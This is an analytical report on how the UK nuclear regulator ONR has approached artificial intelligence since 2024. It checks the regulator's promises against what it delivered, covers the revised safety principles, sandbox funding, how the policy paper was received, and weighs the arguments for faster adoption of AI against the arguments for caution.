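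However, if the device allows the AI very little freedom, the AI may offer no advantage over ordinary equipment. Some tasks also have no simple check. Weld reading is probably one of them, since a conventional device that could reliably tell a good film from a bad one would make the AI unnecessary. Adelard points out that having a person supervise the AI instead helps only if they can recognise a failure and act in time.

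Adelard therefore recommends starting with AI that cannot interfere with safety functions, such as maintenance predictions. AI with a modest safety role would come next, where conventional monitors can catch its failures. Harder cases would follow, such as AI that cannot be fully checked by monitors but leaves the plant in a safe state if it fails. Safety-critical AI would come last, under tight restrictions, and Adelard accepts that it may never be feasible in some critical applications.

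Adelard's programme of research and deployment has three overlapping phases. In the first, researchers identify the gaps. In the second, ONR updates its principles and guidance and accepts the first AI systems for undemanding safety roles. The third includes AI in control rooms. When Adelard drew up the programme in 2021, it allowed one to two years for the first phase. In March 2026 it judged that the industry was "still in the early stages of Phase 1". The pace depends partly on how much the industry wants AI and on research outside the nuclear sector, so ONR is not solely to blame for the delay.

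So far, operators' use of AI has done little to test the existing rules or ONR's skills. In April 2024, ONR reported no critical use in the civil nuclear sector. Two years later, it wrote that there were only limited examples of AI in operational use, particularly in support of safety-related functions. The later statement also covers countries outside Britain, and "safety-related" includes less important functions than "critical" does, so it is not evidence that critical use has begun.

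## What ONR promised, what it delivered and how the paper was received

### The commitments

ONR's April 2024 paper set out plans for "the next twelve months and beyond". Most of its promises had no deadline. Three of the promised documents had deadlines, but ONR was writing two of them with other countries. The third was new guidance for its own inspectors, which ONR could finish alone.

Most of the evidence about what followed comes from ONR. It includes ONR's web page on AI as it stood in April 2026, the report on the second sandbox that ONR completed that month, and the May news item announcing the report. ONR then opened a consultation on its safety principles, described in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In the table, "unknown" means there is no firm evidence either way.

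| Promise in April 2024 | Stated date | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release new guidance on regulating AI for inspectors | Within twelve months, so by April 2025 | Unknown: ONR's AI page listed none in April 2026 | ONR, AI page |
| Update published guidance as the use of AI matures | None | Partial: ONR consulted on new Safety Assessment Principles and expected to publish them in December 2026 | ONR, consultation news |
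| Run further sandboxes | None | Partial: ONR led one more, from September 2025 to March 2026 | ONR, sandbox report |
| Publish a joint paper with the American and Canadian regulators | Later in 2024 | On time: September 2024 | ONR, sandbox report |
| Help write a technical document for the International Atomic Energy Agency | Late 2024 | Late: still in preparation in April 2026 | ONR, sandbox report |
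| Publish the second phase of its AI research | None, but work was to start in April 2024 | Delivered: two reports in April 2026 | ONR, sandbox report |
| Train inspectors through the ONR Academy | "When appropriate" | Partial: ONR was investing in further training in May 2026 | ONR, sandbox news |

The joint paper got some attention in the trade press, including World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. ONR wanted the research to establish which regulatory approaches it needed to develop for AI in safety, protective security and cyber security. Adelard produced the two reports, and ONR published them about two years after the work was due to begin. ONR had set no date for the reports, but they came out a year after the inspector guidance was due, so the timetable for the guidance left little room for research that should have informed it.

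### Guidance and training for inspectors

In April 2026, ONR's AI page listed consultation, research, sandboxes, the reply to the white paper and the joint principles under "What we have done", but no guidance for inspectors. ONR said it was working with other national regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, to produce guidance on the safe use of AI.

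ONR's sandbox report lists documents that participants found informative, and this list also contains no ONR guidance on AI for inspectors. ONR usually publishes its guidance for inspectors, so a finished guide would probably have appeared in one of these two places. But ONR could have circulated a guide internally or added a passage on AI to an existing technical guide, so its absence from both places doesn't show that ONR broke the promise.

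Inspectors can draw on other material, such as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body. ONR gave advice and critical feedback on it. The publication groups the risks of using AI in safety systems under ten headings and relies heavily on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It helps with the engineering, but it is written for many industries and does not specify how much evidence ONR wants for a particular nuclear claim. Adelard had found that ONR's own guidance was weakest on this point.

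The training promise is harder to judge because ONR promised it "when appropriate", without a deadline. ONR planned to share lessons from the second sandbox by mid-2026, through an internal bulletin and "innovation cafés", which are informal staff discussions of new technology. It didn't state how many inspectors had taken AI training or what the training covered, so it is impossible to tell whether inspectors in general are better prepared than in 2024 or only the few who took part in the sandbox.

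### AI in the revised safety principles

ONR began reviewing its Safety Assessment Principles in September 2025. ONR (2025) planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026, but it did not open the consultation until 27 July. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version.

ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) addresses AI in its principle on how dutyholders produce safety cases. If a dutyholder uses AI to generate part of a safety case, the owner of the case should oversee its use closely enough to be sure that the material suits its purpose. If AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis, the owner should make this clear to the reader. This is a sensible addition, because an inspector may want to check an AI-written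 fault analysis differently from one by an experienced engineer. However, it covers AI used to prepare safety cases, whereas the April 2024 paper was mostly about AI that operates on the site.

The principle most relevant to AI in a safety system is the one on programmable safety systems, which does not name AI. ONR has replaced the older term "computer-based" so that the principle includes chips whose logic engineers configure for a particular job. ONR still expects good production and independent assessment. Designers who cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system alone may use diverse systems, each with a lower reliability target. This could help an operator that pairs an AI system with a conventional device. The principle doesn't mention training data, although Adelard had identified data as a regulatory gap five years earlier.

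Some of the draft's general principles would also apply to AI. One is that designers should consider how much time and information people need to take over when an automated function fails. An operator who has watched an AI controller work well for months may need more time than the designer expects.

ONR seems to have deliberately left out a separate principle for AI in safety systems. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) explains that it also left out the principles on graphite in Britain's gas-cooled reactors, because it wants the new edition to be technology-neutral. General principles should last longer, but they leave more detail to the technical guides beneath them. An inspector assessing an AI system would therefore depend even more on the kind of guidance that ONR promised for April 2025.

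The consultation document mentions AI only as a tool that ONR used, with human oversight, to help draft the new text. None of its questions mentions AI, though respondents could raise it where ONR invites suggestions on future technologies. ONR is open to another revision after 2026 if some topics need more time. The current revision covers only nuclear safety, whereas ONR's 2024 promise to update guidance followed a description of both its safety principles and its security principles, which are a separate document. The outcome so far is therefore partial, and the final text could still differ from the draft.

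The Environment Agency has similarly looked at its own rules on radioactive substances. According to ONR, research the Agency commissioned in 2024 found no significant problems with its permit conditions. It also found that the Agency's regulatory principles could generally accommodate digital and robotic innovation, including AI, but might need minor amendments for clarity.

### The late international document

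The IAEA document grew out of a week-long meeting that ONR chaired in Vienna in October 2023, with 67 attendees from 25 countries. ONR took a leading role in drafting and editing the document. In April 2024, it expected the document to appear late that year as "Safety Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Power Plants". In April 2026, when the document was more than a year late, ONR described it as still in preparation. It is not clear whether the IAEA has published it since.

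ONR gives no reason for the delay. The title planned in 2024 referred only to safety, but ONR's 2026 description also includes security, so a wider scope may have added work. ONR shares control of the timetable with the IAEA, so it is less responsible for this delay than it would be if the document were its own.

The IAEA has published a different document on AI, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, but it does not fulfil the 2024 commitment. The document, which participants in the second sandbox used, gives a broad introduction to current uses of AI, data handling and the management of AI systems over their lives.

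### Who pays for sandboxes

ONR won £261,028 for the second sandbox in a competition run by the Regulatory Innovation Office, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. The office is a government body that promotes faster regulation of new technology. The money came from the AI Capability Fund, which offered regulators up to £3.6 million in total. The first sandbox also relied on a competitive grant, from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund.

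These grants have largely set the timetable. ONR promised more sandboxes in April 2024 but began the next one 17 months later, when the government announced the winners. It then had seven months to bring together more than 20 people from ten organisations and finish the work. To make future sandboxes less dependent on such grants, ONR has put forward three options:

- The industry could pay, perhaps through a forum of the companies' heads of innovation, which would agree on priorities.
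- ONR could offer a lighter service that tests an idea early for fundamental flaws, with fewer outside participants.
- The industry could run its own sandboxes and invite regulators to contribute on specific points. ONR warns that the results might differ from those of a regulator's sandbox.

Companies have a financial reason to contribute. ONR's report roughly estimates that automated weld reading could be worth about £20 million to a typical new power station project. Sellafield has published an estimate that better measurement of sludge could save £100 million to £500 million. Even a small part of either sum would pay for several exercises like the second one. The lighter service may suit smaller suppliers better, because a full sandbox takes a lot of staff time no matter who pays for it.

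ONR gave itself until the end of 2026 to review these options and finish a handbook for future sandboxes. It also plans to meet the participants again in early 2027 to track progress on their AI projects. Each action has a named owner and a target date, so outsiders will find them easier to check than most of the promises from 2024.

### Reactions to the regulators as a group

Much of the comment in spring 2024 was about the regulators' updates as a whole. The government collected the updates on one web page and, according to the technology trade association techUK, committed to reviewing them as part of its wider work on AI regulation. It is unclear whether ministers published a review or what they thought of ONR's paper.

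techUK welcomed the updates as a first step. It found the most comprehensive plans among four regulators with large digital responsibilities: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. It called the energy regulator Ofgem's update "light". Its main worry was money and staff. The medicines regulator had about three full-time equivalent staff working on AI as a medical device and expected to have 7.5 a year later, which techUK thought was very unlikely to meet growing demand.

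techUK did not mention ONR, so its response is neither praise nor criticism of ONR's paper. Two of its arguments do apply to ONR's situation. It pointed out that project grants help with separate pieces of work but do not raise a regulator's overall funding, which is the difficulty ONR later described with its sandboxes. It also suggested that regulators share a pool of AI experts, as ONR itself had proposed in 2023. The medicines regulator's staffing figures also show that a regulator could answer the ministers' question about capability with numbers, which ONR did not do.

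### Reactions to ONR's paper

The law firm Burges Salmon published a summary covering only ONR's paper, *ONR publishes policy paper outlining its ‘Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation’*, in which Truman, Callard and Hall set out ONR's measures under each of the five principles. They contrast Britain's approach with the European Union's AI Act but don't compare ONR with other British regulators or judge whether ONR's claim of alignment is justified.

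Burges Salmon's version of ONR's text is mostly accurate, but it changes what dutyholders must explain. ONR wrote that they must understand and be able to explain what could happen if an AI system fails. Burges Salmon wrote that they must explain the effects of a "failure to deploy AI", which would require an operator to justify not using it. ONR separately lets people raise concerns about a site's failure to adopt AI, but that does not require the operator to justify its decision.

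The other error concerns the victims' review scheme, which covers decisions *not* to prosecute or to stop a prosecution. Burges Salmon describes it as a way to challenge a decision to prosecute.

Burges Salmon's summary also leaves out the promise of new inspector guidance within twelve months, though it lists several of ONR's other plans. A client who read only the summary would not have known to look for the guidance in 2025.

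There is little evidence of what the nuclear industry thought of the paper. ONR reports that the companies in the second sandbox agreed the exercise would help speed up the use of AI, but they were commenting on the sandbox, two years later, and had only limited input into ONR's report. It is unclear whether trade unions or Parliament responded to the paper.

Salisbury CND, a local campaign group, reposted a related New Civil Engineer item without comment in *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025). The item was about "AI-enhanced drafting" of nuclear safety assessments, but ONR's plan was narrower. It was using AI to help rewrite the principles its inspectors work from, and had not announced that AI would assess the safety of nuclear sites.

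### How the government and ONR later used the work

ONR's sandboxes attracted more official attention than the paper. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, published 47 recommendations. According to ONR, the Taskforce cited the sandbox work as a successful example. It probably meant the 2023 pilot, since the second exercise still had four months to run. In recommendation 41, the Taskforce asked the government to set up a "nuclear digital programme" to increase the use of digital technologies, including AI, in safety, regulation and engineering. The government accepted all 47 in March 2026.

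In its 2026 sandbox report, ONR repeats almost word for word the April 2024 paper's passage on oversight and the dutyholder's legal accountability, and applies it to contracts with AI suppliers. The report also adds detail that the paper lacked. If a supplier changes a model in a way that could invalidate earlier evidence, the contract needs to support secure and traceable updates. Because attackers could tamper with outside data, models and software, ONR also expects strict checks on suppliers and a rigorous record of where these come from. It advises dutyholders to settle these matters early in their dealings with suppliers.

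### The case for speed and the case for caution

The Taskforce argues that AI should be adopted faster because it could help across nuclear programmes, for example with safety assurance and predictive maintenance. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority believes that automated sorting could send waste to the right place more accurately, "remove people from harm" and save money.

Delay can be dangerous at old waste facilities. ONR notes in its draft principles that how fast a plant processes waste can be a significant safety issue when the waste, the equipment or the building is deteriorating. An AI system that speeds up the work might therefore reduce the overall risk even if it makes some mistakes. In its corporate plan for 2026–27, ONR writes of a "climate of urgency" and commits to working differently, but insists that safety and security remain "paramount".

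ONR also makes many of the arguments for caution. AI can fail in less predictable ways than ordinary software, and there is often little real-world data for comparing it with the alternatives. Staff who rely on it may gradually lose the skills they need to check it. ONR considers this particularly important where a person is supposed to make the final decision or must step in when the AI is unavailable. A system that works on one site needs a new assessment before another site uses it, so a successful trial may save other sites less time than its supporters hope.

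The argument for speed is strongest where the present method exposes people to radiation or leaves hazardous waste in an ageing building. It is much weaker for a reactor's protection system, where conventional equipment already works and an operator would gain little by replacing it early. The Taskforce's recommendation and the government's acceptance of it do not change the evidence a dutyholder needs in either case.

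In 2024 ONR promised to support the safe deployment of AI "without compromising our independence". By April 2026 it was saying on its AI page that it would "actively encourage the deployment of AI" on licensed sites. A regulator can encourage companies to try a technology and still reject a poor safety case, and ONR leaves formal assessments to a team separate from the sandbox. But if ONR measures its success partly by how much AI the industry adopts, its inspectors may find it harder to refuse a project that ONR has helped to promote.
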